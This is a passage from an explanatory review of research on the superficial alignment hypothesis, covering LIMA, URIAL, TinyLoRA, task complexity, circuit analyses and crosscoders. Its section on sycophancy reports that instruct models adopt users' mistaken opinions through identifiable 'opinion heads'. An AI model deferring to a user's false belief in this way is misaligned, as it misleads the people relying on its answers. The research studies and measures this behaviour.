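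### A thousand examples

To find out how few examples are enough, Zhou and colleagues fine-tuned LLaMA 65B on exactly 1,000 pairs, about 750,000 tokens in all. They took 750 pairs from Stack Exchange, wikiHow and Reddit, wrote 200 themselves and adapted 50 from Super-NaturalInstructions. The requests were varied, but the responses were all in the style of a helpful assistant. The model, called LIMA, had no preference training. Crowd workers then compared its responses to 300 prompts with those of other models from April 2023:

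| Other model | Workers preferred LIMA or saw no clear difference |
|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 43% |
| Claude | 46% |
| Bard (Google) | 58% |
| text-davinci-003 (OpenAI) | 65% |

They also tended to prefer LIMA to a version of Alpaca with the same base model and 52 times as many training examples. In a separate experiment with a 7-billion-parameter model, training on better answers and more varied questions improved ChatGPT's ratings of the responses, but using up to 16 times as many Stack Exchange examples did not.

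Each of LIMA's training examples had a single request and response. The model failed on 15 of 42 turns in ten longer test conversations. Zhou and colleagues then added 30 conversations to the training data and repeated the test with the same opening prompts. The new model failed on 1 of 46 turns, and the share of excellent responses rose from 45.2% to 76.1%. Thirty conversations seem too few to teach a model from scratch how to keep track of a discussion, so pre-training had probably supplied most of that skill.

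The comparisons with other models are weaker evidence, because raters can overlook factual errors in a well-styled response, as they did in the False Promise study. LIMA's results therefore show that 1,000 examples can produce a likeable assistant, but not that they are enough for tasks with right and wrong answers.

### More examples on harder tasks

Raghavendra, Nath and Hendryx (2024), in *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis*, tested such tasks. They fine-tuned Llama 2, Llama 3 and Mistral base models on between 100 and 10,000 examples of mathematics, programming, instruction following or questions that take several steps to answer. The score P rose with the number of examples D approximately as a power law:

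P ∝ D^(1/b)

The constant b depends on the model and the task. If b were 4, 16 times as many examples would double the score. Accuracy cannot exceed 100%, so the curve must flatten eventually, but scores were still rising well beyond 1,000 examples.

They also trained one copy of Llama 3 8B on LIMA's data and another on 1,000 examples from GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. The LIMA copy solved 14.7% of the GSM8K test problems and the mathematics copy solved 46.5%. But when GPT-4o compared their responses using the judging prompt from the LIMA study, it chose the LIMA copy's response 84.4% of the time and the mathematics copy's 0.24%. Conversational style evidently affected its choices more than correctness did, which is a further reason to distrust preference tests as a measure of ability.

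Raghavendra and colleagues sorted the models' mistakes by type. Most of the improvement in formatting came from the first 100 examples, while reasoning errors kept falling with more data. They conclude that the hypothesis may hold for style but not for reasoning. *Reinforcement Learning Unlearns Corrupted SFT Reasoning* (2026) describes a similar split in a small OLMo 2 model, where a little SFT taught the form of a solution and reinforcement learning then improved the reasoning.

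However, rising scores do not prove that the model is learning a new skill. A person who understands percentages may still make fewer mistakes after a hundred exercises. Raghavendra and colleagues write that training may improve a model's reasoning or teach it to apply the reasoning it already has.

Their experiment on new facts is clearer. They collected 100 news events from after the end of Llama 3 8B's pre-training data and wrote two questions about each. One asked for the fact directly, such as who had the most-streamed song of 2023 on Spotify (Miley Cyrus). The other required a further step, such as naming that singer's father. They then fine-tuned two models on the direct questions and their answers. One was the base model, and the other had first been through SFT on older questions that take several steps:

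| Model | Direct questions, before and after | Two-step questions, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 8% → 65% | 12% → 37% |
| Model with earlier practice in multi-step questions | 32% → 81% | 27% → 55% |

The direct questions were in the training data, so those scores mostly measure memory. The two-step questions required the models to combine a new fact with something they already knew, and SFT improved those scores too. A model can therefore gain usable knowledge after pre-training. This contradicts the hypothesis as Raghavendra and colleagues state it, that all of a model's knowledge comes from pre-training. It is compatible with the earlier version by Zhou and colleagues, who wrote "almost entirely", because a hundred news items add very little to what a model learns from trillions of tokens.

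### Small changes to the network

The most extreme evidence about weights comes from reinforcement learning. Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, raised Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's score on GSM8K from 76% to 91% by training just 13 numbers, which take up 26 bytes. Their method, TinyLoRA, changes each weight matrix W as follows:

W′ = W + U × Σ × (v₁P₁ + v₂P₂ + …) × Vᵀ

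U, Σ and V come from a standard decomposition of W, and the P matrices are random and fixed. Training adjusts only v₁, v₂ and so on, and many matrices in the network share these values. The change can therefore be described with 13 numbers, although it affects a very large number of weights, in patterns that the method fixes in advance.

Three things limit what this result shows. The model had already been through instruction tuning, so the experiment does not show that training 13 numbers can turn a base model into an assistant. When Morris and colleagues used SFT instead of reinforcement learning, training 13 numbers brought the score only to 83%, and SFT worked best with at least a million. The size of the gain is also uncertain, because another table in the paper gives the model a score of 88.2% on GSM8K before this training, which would leave much less room for improvement. Averaged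 over six mathematics tests, training 13 numbers raised the score from 40.3 to 50.1, while training all 7.6 billion weights raised it to 55.2.

Chen, Perin and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment*, limited where the change could occur. A language model's last layer converts its final activations into a score for each possible token. They froze the rest of a Llama 2 base model and trained only this layer to match the token probabilities of Llama 2 Chat, which has had both SFT and RLHF. If tuning only changes how a model expresses itself, they reasoned, a new output layer should be enough. The table shows scores on GSM8K and on TruthfulQA, a test of whether a model repeats common misconceptions:

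| Version | GSM8K (7B) | GSM8K (13B) | TruthfulQA (7B) | TruthfulQA (13B) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 3.7% | 6.6% | 34% | 23% |
| Base model with new output layer | 14.0% | 22.6% | 66% | 55% |
| Llama 2 Chat | 23.0% | 32.4% | 68% | 71% |

The new layer also matched Llama 2 Chat on tests of toxic and harmful responses. In mathematics, it achieved an average of 58% of the chat model's gain.

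In one GSM8K problem, the task is to find the total cost of several dozen pastries. The base model added up the prices per dozen and ignored the quantities. With the new output layer, it began "To find the total cost", worked out the three subtotals correctly, and then wrote that $204 + $160 + $330 = $894. Llama 2 Chat gave the right total, $694. The example suggests how a change of style can improve reasoning: an opening that leads to step-by-step work gives the frozen layers an easier problem, though it does not make them better at addition.

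Chen and colleagues treat whatever the output layer can't learn as deeper knowledge, but tuning could also change how earlier layers use information that is already there. Laubrock (2026), in *Represented but misread*, found evidence of this in six open models. He trained linear probes, simple classifiers that take a model's activations as input, to tell whether statements were true, including statements containing "not". The probes were almost always right, even for base models whose own answers were poor. Post-training corrected the answers, and the change depended on weights in the middle of the network. The probes also did well at telling human-written from AI-written German texts, but on this task post-training made the models' answers worse on average. Tuning can therefore improve or worsen a model's use of information from its input without adding to that information. However, a probe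 learns from labelled examples, so its success shows only that the information is present. Evidence about whether the tuned model uses the same circuits as the base model would be more direct.

### Prompts in place of training

Lin, Ravichander and colleagues (2023), in *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs*, compared base and tuned models one token at a time. They had Llama 2 7B Chat answer 1,000 requests, always choosing its most probable token. At each position, they gave the base model the request and the chat model's response so far, and checked where the base model ranked the chat model's next token. The base model ranked it first 77.7% of the time and in the top three 92.2% of the time. The largest differences involved words such as "However", "Here" and "cannot", which organise an answer or begin a refusal. Words that carried the facts were usually the base model's first choice too. The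 differences shrank as a response went on. Two other pairs of models, whose tuned versions had only had SFT, gave similar results.

This is good evidence that the base model has most of the relevant knowledge, but it can make the two models seem more alike than they are. At each step, the base model continues text from a model that is already answering well, so it never has to write the answer itself. If it agreed with each token independently 77.7% of the time, its chance of producing the same 200-token response on its own would be 0.777²⁰⁰, or about 1 in 10²². Real disagreements are not independent, but even one can matter. In the pastry problem, the decisive difference between Llama 2 Chat and its base model was a 6 in place of an 8.

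Reasoning models differ from ordinary ones in a more lasting way. In *What makes Reasoning Models Different?*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2025) applied the same method to a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model trained on DeepSeek R1's traces. A 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model without such training disagreed with it on about 20% of tokens early in the response, then on a steady 30% or so later. Many disagreements came at the start of a sentence, on words such as "wait" and "perhaps". The difference in size can't be the main cause, because a 1.5-billion-parameter model trained on R1's traces disagreed much less. Li and colleagues conclude that reasoning is less superficial than instruction following. However, most of the words involved are stylistic, and the result doesn't show whether the base model could continue well after writing "wait" itself.

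If the base model mainly needs a good start, a prompt might provide it. Lin and colleagues wrote one called URIAL, which consists of general instructions for an assistant and three worked examples, 1,011 tokens in all. The example responses restate the question, give a detailed numbered list and end with a summary. Judge models from OpenAI then scored responses to 1,000 requests from 1 to 5 on six qualities, including helpfulness, accuracy and safety. The averages were:

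| Base model | With a simple template | With URIAL | Tuned version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 2.90 | 4.33 | 4.47 |
| Mistral 7B | not reported | 4.63 | 4.44 |
| Llama 2 70B | 3.33 | 4.74 | 4.67 |

With the URIAL prompt, the larger Llama model and Mistral did better than their developers' own tuned versions. But the style of the examples probably influenced the judges as well as the models. Llama 2 7B scored 4.16 for accuracy with URIAL and 3.56 with plain examples and no general instructions, although its weights and knowledge were the same. It may have given better answers with URIAL, or the judge may have found well-organised answers more convincing.

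Results are again less favourable in mathematics. In Chen and colleagues' tests, URIAL raised Llama 2 7B's score on GSM8K only from 3.7% to 4.9%, while the chat model scored 23.0%. Lin and colleagues themselves say that tuning may still be necessary for coding, mathematics and agents.

### Following instructions after unrelated training

A prompt like URIAL still shows the model what an assistant does. Hewitt, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Instruction Following without Instruction Tuning*, found that a base model can learn to follow instructions from training that seems to leave out something essential. They started from Llama 2 7B and an early version of OLMo 7B. In one experiment, they trained the models on LIMA's responses and left the instructions blank. In others, they kept the instructions but used only one kind of task. They then measured how often a judge model preferred the result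 to the same base model after ordinary instruction tuning on LIMA. A win rate of 50% would mean that the two were equally good:

| Change to the base model | Llama 2 7B | OLMo 7B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.4% | 4.7% |
| LIMA responses without instructions | 43.3% | 43.7% |
| School mathematics | 23.7% | 30.3% |
| Poems | 22.9% | 21.9% |
| Short Python programs | 16.9% | 10.4% |
| Recipes | 14.6% | 21.5% |
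| Chess games | 2.1% | 6.3% |

The models that had trained on responses alone did nearly as well as the instruction-tuned ones. Hewitt and colleagues explain this by comparing two probabilities in the base model:

P(right response | instruction) > P(response to a different instruction | instruction)

This was true for 80.4% of the pairs they tested with Llama 2's base model and 77.4% with the instruction-tuned version. The base model can already match answers to requests, but it gives other kinds of text a higher probability than any answer. Suppose that after a request for a tiramisu recipe, it gives a second request a probability of 10⁻³, a suitable recipe 10⁻⁹ and a biography of Napoleon 10⁻¹⁵. If training on responses makes every answer 100 million times more likely, the recipe rises to 0.1 and the biography to 10⁻⁷. The recipe is now the most likely of the three, even though the training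 didn't show the model which answer belongs to which request.

The results for single tasks are more surprising, because poems are bad examples of how to answer most questions. When asked how US states got their names, the model tuned on poems gave an ordinary explanation. The mathematics model also answered most questions normally, but often ended with the four hash signs and a number that mark the final answer in GSM8K. The chess model was the exception and responded to almost everything with a list of moves. Hewitt and colleagues suggest that this is partly because nearly all chess games open in one of a few ways, so the model learns to give those openings very high probability.

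Finally, they wrote three rules by hand and applied them to Llama 2 without any training. The rules steadily raise the probability of ending the response, lower the probability of words already used, and change the probabilities of 15 particular tokens by fixed amounts. At each step, the program multiplies the base model's probabilities by those from the rules and rescales the results to add up to 1. This version won 24.4% of comparisons, and removing any one rule reduced that to between 10.4% and 16.3%.

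The rules contain no information about any subject, so they cannot have taught the model what to say. They may have helped mainly by keeping the model from repeating itself and making it end its responses, as tuning on Self-Instruct data may have done for GPT-3. A win rate of 24.4% against a model tuned on only about a thousand examples is also modest. The researchers printed three sample responses and considered only one, on the rules of kickball, really good.

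Instruction data in pre-training could have made all these results easier to achieve. Hewitt and colleagues could not rule this out for Llama 2, but OLMo's developers had not deliberately included any in this early version, and the two models gave similar results. The single-task experiments also matter in practice, because a company that fine-tunes a base model to write recipes may end up with a general chatbot. Hewitt and colleagues recommend testing its safety accordingly.

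### The length of the shortest program

It is hard to compare a thousand examples with 13 numbers or a page of prompt. Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, convert all three into bits. They define the complexity of a task T at a score δ in two ways:

C(T, δ) = length of the shortest program that scores at least δ on T

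C(T, δ | model) = the same, for programs that can use the model's weights at no cost

A program that solves school mathematics problems from scratch would presumably be very long. If a short program can solve them by using a pre-trained model, most of the necessary information must be in the model. The hypothesis then becomes that a pre-trained model makes a short program sufficient for many complex and useful tasks.

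In practice, each program is a Python script together with a prompt, a set of fine-tuning examples, or the weights of a LoRA adapter. Its length excludes standard software libraries. Each adapter weight normally adds 16 bits. The researchers compress prompts and examples using the model's own predictions, so that a token with probability p adds −log₂ p bits. Predictable text therefore adds little to the length. A token with probability 0.5 adds 1 bit, and one with probability 0.9 adds about 0.15.

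They applied this to GSM8K using Olmo 3 32B from before midtraining. Without adaptation, none of the pre-trained models they tested solved more than 29.6% of the problems. With a program of 4,358 bits (about 545 bytes), Olmo 3 32B solved 72.2%. Much of that length is the Python script, which takes 3,704 bits for their prompting methods. If the program used one of these methods, the prompt itself took only 654 bits (about 82 bytes).

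A program this short can't contain the answers. GSM8K has about 1,300 test problems, so 4,358 bits would allow roughly 3.3 bits for each, while even an arbitrary two-digit number takes about 6.6 bits. Nearly all of the ability to solve the problems must therefore come from the model.

Vergara-Browne and colleagues can also use the framework to answer the earlier objections. Raghavendra and colleagues showed that the best possible score takes a lot of data, but a short program may still be enough for a good score. A program of 151 kilobytes raised Olmo 3 32B's score to 78.4%, and much longer ones hardly improved on that. Chen and colleagues' method trains an output layer, which has so many weights that the resulting program is long, and other programs of the same length or shorter score higher. The method's failure to match the chat model is therefore weak evidence about what a short program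 can do.

The reply works partly because it changes the hypothesis. The new version leaves out the claim that tuning teaches only style, and it covers "many" tasks rather than all of them, so a failure on any one task cannot refute it.

Vergara-Browne and colleagues then compared models before and after post-training. For the pre-trained Olmo 3 7B, their best score on GSM8K was 67.6%, which took a program of about 5 million bits (625 kilobytes). Their best score on IFEval took about 25 million bits. After post-training, making the program longer than about 10,000 bits (1.25 kilobytes) had little effect on either score. That is about 500 times shorter than the program behind the pre-trained model's best GSM8K score. They interpret this to mean that post-training makes abilities from pre-training much easier to reach.

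All the figures are upper bounds, because no method can calculate the length of the shortest program. A better prompt for the pre-trained model could shrink the gap. The complexity of a task without any model is even harder to estimate, so the researchers can't say how much information about the task the model contains. The post-training data for these models included training data for both GSM8K and IFEval, which could explain part of the effect, so the researchers also tested translation and a language inference task. The pre-trained versions date from before midtraining, so the comparison also includes the effects of that stage.

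One result does not fit the original hypothesis well. For the 3-billion-parameter SmolLM3, no program raised the pre-trained version's score on GSM8K above 58.4%, even by updating every weight on 395,000 mathematics examples. After midtraining and post-training, the best score was 82.8%. Unless a much better program exists for the pre-trained version, the later stages seem to have made the model better at mathematics as well as easier to adapt.

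### Easy to reach or already known?

The fact that a short program is enough does not show that the model already knew how to do the task. Suppose that Ana and Ben each receive a page written in a simple cipher. Ana decoded the same page yesterday and remembers it, so she needs only the message "Please write out the plain text." Ben has never seen the page, and his message is "Move every letter back three places." Both messages are a few words long, and both people produce the correct text. Ben already knew the alphabet and how to count, but he could not have read the page without the key in his message.

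A measure of length shows that little information was missing, but not whether that information was a request or a key. For GSM8K, an 82-byte prompt could show the model that it should work step by step and then stop, which would be more like a request. The 1,000 reasoning traces in the s1 experiment may have been more like a key, since they taught the model to check its work and try again.

The length of a key also does not show how hard it is to find. If the page used a randomly scrambled alphabet, the key would still take only 88 bits, or 11 bytes, but there would be about 4 × 10²⁶ possible keys. Similarly, Morris and colleagues needed about 90,000 attempts at GSM8K problems to set their 13 numbers. Vergara-Browne and colleagues count only the length of the finished program, not the work of finding it. An ability can therefore take very few bits to describe but be unavailable to anyone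 without the data or computing power to search for it.

*On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training* (2026) draws a more useful distinction between training that makes a model more likely to do what it already could and training that adds behaviour that was out of its reach. SFT can do either, depending on what its examples contain. One way to tell the two apart is to change the content of the training data and see whether the ability still appears. If it does, the data probably drew out an ability the model already had. If it appears only with the right content, the data may have made it possible.

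By this test, the hypothesis is best supported for general instruction following. Training on poems made models answer questions about US states, and the poems cannot have taught them the answers. The evidence on mathematics is mixed. Training on 1,000 GSM8K examples produced a much higher score than training on 1,000 LIMA examples, so the content mattered, but the GSM8K examples also showed the model how to set out its work. For new facts, the content is essential, since Llama 3 could not have learned from poems who had the most-streamed song of 2023.

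## What changes inside the network

Researchers can also look inside the network to tell whether tuning adds abilities or brings out existing ones. If it adds them, parts of the network should take over jobs they did not do in the base model (rewiring). If it mostly brings out existing ones, the parts that did a job before tuning should still do it afterwards, but with more or less influence on the output (reweighting, which some researchers call gating). The evidence so far comes mostly from small models and favours reweighting for several tasks, with refusal as the clearest exception.

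### Layers, heads and circuits

A language model processes text in a stack of layers, 32 of them in Llama 3.1 8B. At each position in the text, it keeps a long list of numbers called activations. Each layer adds to these numbers, first through its attention heads, which bring in information from earlier positions, and then through its feed-forward part.

*Position-aware Automatic Circuit Discovery* (Haklay, Orgad and colleagues, 2025) defines a circuit as the smallest part of a model's computation that carries out a specific task. Researchers find circuits mainly through patching and ablation. In patching, they run the model on two prompts, copy one component's output from the first run into the second, and check whether the answer changes. In ablation, they remove a component's contribution, usually by replacing its output with zero or with its average over many prompts. If the answer gets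 worse, the model was using that component.

### Prompts that contradict stored facts

Pandere, Ranka and colleagues (2026), in *Rewired or Gated?*, used these techniques to study what happens when a prompt contradicts a fact the model learned in pre-training. One prompt reads "Lionel Messi plays the sport of basketball. Lionel Messi plays the sport of". The model will continue with "basketball" if it follows the prompt and "soccer" if it relies on its pre-training. Earlier research had found two kinds of attention head that affect the answer, mostly in the later layers. Context heads raise the score of the prompt's answer and memory heads raise the score of the answer learned in pre-training, though many heads do some of both.

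The researchers gave prompts like this to the base and instruct versions of three models. They used 764 prompts for Llama and Qwen and 870 for Gemma. They also tried a longer form of each false claim. For Messi, this was a short passage about a professional basketball player in the NBA. The table shows how often each model gave the false answer:

| Model | Terse claim, base | Terse claim, instruct | Passage, base | Passage, instruct |
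|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 67.5% | 26.3% | 98.3% | 95.4% |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 64.5% | 22.0% | 100.0% | 87.8% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 87.0% | 36.9% | 99.7% | 99.2% |

Instruction tuning made models less likely to accept a user's claims when those claims were terse, but it made little difference when they were presented in longer passages. Pandere and colleagues conclude that tuning makes models less likely to accept unsupported contradictions but leaves them susceptible to well-written falsehoods.

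The base models' answers may have a simpler explanation. The terse prompt begins to repeat its own first sentence, so a model that just continues the repetition will write "basketball" whatever it has learned about Messi. Besides being more persuasive than the terse claims, the passages mention the false answer several times and end in a question-and-answer format. The change in behaviour is large and consistent, but copying may explain as much of it as trust does.

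To find the heads responsible, the researchers measured how much a small change in each head's output would affect this difference:

score of "basketball" − score of "soccer"

They then compared the ten strongest context heads and the ten strongest memory heads in the base version of each model with those in the instruct version. The overlap between two lists is the number of heads on both divided by the number on at least one. For example, two lists of ten that share nine heads contain 11 different heads, so their overlap is 9/11, or 0.82. The average overlap across the two kinds of head was 0.74 for Llama, 0.60 for Qwen and 0.82 for Gemma, whereas two random lists would share almost no heads.

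Pandere and colleagues decided in advance to count an overlap above 0.6 as reweighting and one below 0.3 as rewiring. Qwen's overlap is just high enough to count as reweighting, but the overlap for its memory heads alone is 0.54, which falls between the two thresholds.

The heads also kept their roles. The researchers gave each head a score between −1 and 1:

role = (pull towards the prompt − pull towards memory) / (sum of the sizes of both pulls)

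For example, a head that adds 3 to the score of "basketball" and 1 to that of "soccer" has a role of (3 − 1)/(3 + 1) = 0.5, so it favours the prompt. After tuning, the role changed sign in only two or three heads in each family. The connections between components changed more. The overlap between the 50 most important connections before and after tuning was 0.61 in Llama, 0.54 in Gemma and 0.39 in Qwen. Tuning therefore seems to involve some rerouting as well as reweighting.

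Ablation confirmed that the context heads affect the answer. Removing the top five had these effects on how often the model gave the false answer to terse claims:

| Model | Base | Instruct |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | −31 points | −10 points |
| Qwen2.5 3B | −41 points | −12 points |
| Gemma 3 4B | −83 points | −34 points |

The instruct models' share of false answers had less room to fall because it started lower. Removing five random heads from the same half of the network changed the result by 3 points or less on average. Removing the top memory heads instead raised the share of false answers by 4 to 25 points, as expected. In Llama, however, the increase was no larger than the effect of removing some random sets of heads. Pandere and colleagues stress that all 36 of their interventions moved the result in the predicted direction. These were six closely related tests on each of six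 models, so they provide less support than 36 independent tests would.

This is good evidence that much the same attention heads control the choice before and after tuning. It is weaker evidence of what tuning changed to produce such different answers. The heads' average role hardly changed, and the ranking covered only attention heads, so it would not detect a feed-forward layer that had started to send them different information.

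The three models agreed, but all were small, and the result may also not hold for larger ones. Larger models have many more components, and the most capable ones go through far longer post-training, which gives new circuits more opportunity to form. All the prompts came from one data set, at least 60% of them were about athletes, and every answer was a single token. The researchers used no chat template, so the instruct models were tested outside their usual format.

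### Keeping track of boxes

*Fine-Tuning Enhances Existing Mechanisms* (Prakash, Rott Shaham and colleagues, 2024), an earlier study of a different task, also found that circuits survive fine-tuning. It gave models a list of the objects in seven boxes ("The apple is in Box F, the computer is in Box Q", and so on), followed by "Box F contains the". The models had to find the right box in the list and name the object in it.

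In Llama 7B, they found a circuit of 72 attention heads in four groups. It does not simply look up the letter F and the word attached to it. Instead, some heads work out where in the list the right box appears, others pass this position to the end of the prompt, and a final group uses it to fetch the object. The researchers then took three models fine-tuned from Llama 7B and replaced the output of every head outside these 72 with its average:

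| Model | Further training | Accuracy of the whole model | Accuracy with the 72 heads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 7B | None | 66% | 66% |
| Vicuna 7B | Conversations with ChatGPT | 67% | 65% |
| Goat 7B | Arithmetic, with LoRA | 82% | 73% |
| FLoat 7B | Arithmetic, full fine-tuning | 82% | 72% |

Random sets of the same number of heads scored 1% or less. The circuit the researchers found in the base model therefore still works in all three fine-tuned models without adjustment.

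Only Vicuna was instruction-tuned, and it was hardly better at the task than Llama. Its results show that instruction tuning can leave a circuit intact, but there is no improvement to explain. Goat and FLoat improved a great deal after training on arithmetic, which has no obvious connection to a task about boxes. In Goat, the original 72 heads account for 7 points of the 16-point gain, and the rest depends on other heads. When Prakash and colleagues searched for the circuit again in the two arithmetic models, they found about 175 heads, including most of the original ones. The study's title emphasises enhancement, but the results show both stronger old components and additional ones.

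Prakash and colleagues also copied the outputs of Goat's object-fetching heads into the same heads in Llama, and Llama became as accurate as Goat. The rest of Llama could therefore use Goat's activations, which means fine-tuning had not changed how the network represents the information.

*Mechanistically analyzing the effects of fine-tuning on procedurally defined tasks* (Jain, Kirk and colleagues, 2024) studied artificial tasks, where researchers know what a model has learned. An early version, *How does fine-tuning affect your model?*, reports that fine-tuning rarely altered the underlying abilities. Pandere and colleagues also cite a study of arithmetic in which the important components stayed the same while the connections between them shifted, much as they did in Qwen.

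### Recognising an instruction

Tracking boxes and recalling facts are things a base model already does. Instruction tuning might have a larger effect on how a model processes the request itself. Wu, Yao and colleagues (2023), in *From Language Modeling to Instruction Following*, compared models before and after tuning and reported three changes:

- The tuned models recognised which part of a prompt was the instruction, and their responses kept depending on it.
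- Their attention heads picked up more relationships between instruction verbs and other words.
- Their feed-forward layers turned existing knowledge towards the kinds of task that users request.

Pandere and colleagues report that these changes were concentrated in the lower and middle layers. The heads in the Messi experiment were mostly in the upper half of the network, and their typical depth moved by no more than two layers. The two findings are compatible if tuning mainly changes how a model reads a request, so that the later heads respond to different information.

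Base models are also somewhat sensitive to instructions. *Roles of Scaling and Instruction Tuning in Language Perception* (2023) found that the original LLaMA distributed its attention differently when an instruction came before a sentence. This effect faded in LLaMA's deeper layers but grew in those of Alpaca and Vicuna. The deeper layers have more to do with choosing the next word, so this may help the tuned models respond to the instruction rather than only detect it.

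*Do different prompting methods yield a common task representation in language models?* (2025) provides stronger evidence for rewiring. It identified the 20 attention heads that best convey the task when the prompt describes it in words, and the 20 that best convey it when the prompt gives examples. The two sets had few heads in common. In base models, the heads that mattered only for written instructions were on average several layers deeper than those for examples. After post-training, the average depths were almost identical.

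A head cannot move to another layer, so different heads must have entered the top 20. One of the models was Llama 3.2 3B, which also appears in the Messi study, so the same model can show reweighting in one task and something closer to rewiring in another. However, written instructions worked through many heads, each with a small effect. When scores are low and close together, a slight change can alter the top 20 without any head changing its function.

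Developers' training recipes may matter too. Miyashita (2026), in *Check Your LLM's Secret Dictionary!*, examined only the output layer and found that post-training barely changed it in Gemma 2 2B but substantially reorganised it in Qwen2.5 1.5B.

### Heads that carry a user's opinion

Chen, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Mechanisms of Sycophantic Agreement in Language Models*, traced how an instruct model comes to agree with a user who is wrong. They used science questions that the model answered correctly on its own but incorrectly after the user stated a mistaken opinion. In one, the correct answer is (D), helium, but the user believes it is (B), hydrogen.

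Researchers ran Llama 3.1 8B Instruct with and without an opinion in the prompt. They then copied activations at the end of the prompt from the run without the opinion into the run with it, one layer at a time. This began to restore the right answer from about layer 12, although the model did not start to settle on an answer until layer 17. The opinion must therefore affect the activations at the end of the prompt several layers before the model settles on an answer.

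A control experiment helped separate the two steps. The researchers removed the opinion and swapped the labels, so that helium became (B). The model's answer changed to (B) again, this time correctly, and patching had an effect only from layer 17 onward. Heads that mattered in both experiments were probably retrieving the answer. Some earlier heads mattered only when the user had stated an opinion, and the researchers call these "opinion heads". Removing a few of them eliminated most of the sycophancy and reduced accuracy only slightly.

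Eight of the ten strongest opinion heads were also among the top ten in a trivia test with no lettered options, so these heads do not just copy a letter. But when the user asked only "Are you sure?", a different set of heads suppressed the model's original answer. In Mistral and Gemma models, the opinion was spread over more heads than in Llama.

Chen and colleagues tested no base models, so they cannot say whether tuning created the opinion heads or strengthened existing ones. Larger PaLM models were more sycophantic than smaller ones even before instruction tuning, which makes strengthening plausible. Running the same test on the base version of Llama 3.1 8B would check this directly.

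These results need not conflict with the Messi experiment, in which instruct models resisted false claims. Chen and colleagues chose questions on which the model adopted the user's opinion, so their results show how this happens but don't measure how often. The prompts also differ, since the Messi prompt contains a bare statement and theirs contains a user's opinion about a question.

All this work relies on ablation, which can make a component look less important than it is. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) explain why in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*. If one neuron adds 5 to the score of the right answer, and a second neuron responds to the first by subtracting 2, removing the first also stops the second from subtracting, so the score falls by 3 instead of 5. They found many such "counterweights" in four instruct models that were judging whether statements were true, and the base versions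 responded in the same way. A large effect, like that of the context heads, is therefore more informative than a small one, like that of Llama's memory heads.

### A shared dictionary for two models

Model diffing compares two models' activations on the same text to find whatever has changed. Unlike a search for a circuit, it can begin without a task. OpenAI found the "toxic persona" feature with a sparse autoencoder, which works on one model. The crosscoder, one of the main tools for model diffing, extends this method to two.

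A crosscoder learns a single dictionary of concepts for both models. On a given token, concept number 1 has a strength f₁, which is the same for both. It also has a direction in each model's activations, b₁ in the base model and c₁ in the instruct model. Leaving out a constant term, the crosscoder describes the activations as sums:

base activations ≈ f₁ × b₁ + f₂ × b₂ + …

instruct activations ≈ f₁ × c₁ + f₂ × c₂ + …

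Only a few of the strengths are above zero at a time, which makes the concepts easier to interpret. If a concept helps describe both models, both of its directions will have a substantial length. If its direction in the base model has a length of zero, the concept appears to exist only in the instruct model. Early users of crosscoders thought tuning had introduced such concepts.

Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, showed that many of them were not new. The error came from the L1 penalty, a term in the training loss that keeps the number of active concepts low. For each concept, it is proportional to:

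f × (length of b + length of c)

This penalty can shorten a direction until nothing is left. Suppose that f is 1, and that a concept really contributes 3 units to the instruct model's activations and 0.9 to the base model's. In a simplified version of the problem, the crosscoder chooses each length d to minimise:

(real contribution − d)² + λ × d

The number λ sets the strength of the penalty. The best length is the real contribution minus λ/2, or zero if that would be negative. If λ is 2, the instruct direction gets a length of 3 − 1 = 2 and the base direction gets zero. The concept now looks new, although the base model has it at 30% of its strength in the instruct model.

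The penalty can also lead the crosscoder to learn separate "base-only" and "chat-only" entries for a concept that both models share. The penalty depends only on total length, so it is the same for one entry with a direction for each model as for two entries with one direction each. Minder and colleagues found such pairs that pointed in exactly the same direction.

To detect such errors, the researchers used a method they call latent scaling. They took the instruct direction of each suspicious concept and calculated the multiple of it that best fitted each model's real activations. In the example above, the direction has a length of 2, so the best multiples are 1.5 for the instruct model and 0.45 for the base model, and the ratio of base to instruct is 0.3. This ratio should be near 0 for a concept that is truly specific to the instruct model and near 1 for a fully shared one. The researchers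 could tell which of the two errors had occurred by applying the method separately to the part of the activations that the crosscoder had captured and the part it had missed.

### Which concepts were specific to the chat model?

Minder and colleagues tested this on a middle layer of Gemma 2 2B and its instruct version. Most of the 3,176 concepts that the crosscoder with the L1 penalty classified as exclusive to the instruct model failed the test. They then trained a crosscoder with a different rule, BatchTopK, which keeps only the strongest concepts in each batch of text and does not penalise length. It classified fewer concepts as exclusive, and most of these passed.

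One of the remaining concepts responds to questions about the model's own experiences. Its strength was 57 for "When were you scared?" and 16 for "When are people scared?" Another becomes active when the user states something false. Several relate to refusal, with separate concepts for requests for harmful instructions and for remarks based on stereotypes. Others respond to jokes, requests for a summary or the answer length the user wants. About 40% of the exclusive concepts were active mainly on the special tokens of the chat template.

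To see whether these concepts affected behaviour, the researchers added them to the base model's activations and ran the result through the remaining layers of the instruct model. They then measured the remaining gap between the resulting next-token probabilities and the instruct model's for the second to tenth tokens of the response, where the two models differ most. Adding the half of the concepts ranked as most specific to the instruct model closed 50% of the gap, while adding the other half closed only 6%.

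Using the instruct model's activations only at the template tokens worked at least as well as adding the top half of the concepts. This supports the view that the template plays a large part in making the model answer as an assistant. Over whole responses, however, even the full dictionary closed only 59% of the gap, so the crosscoder did not capture much of what tuning had changed.

Researchers cannot use a crosscoder to distinguish a new concept from an old one that has become active on different text, so the surviving concepts do not prove that tuning rewired the network. For example, a base model might have a concept for personal questions in interviews, which tuning then makes active on questions about the model itself.

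### Finding smaller changes

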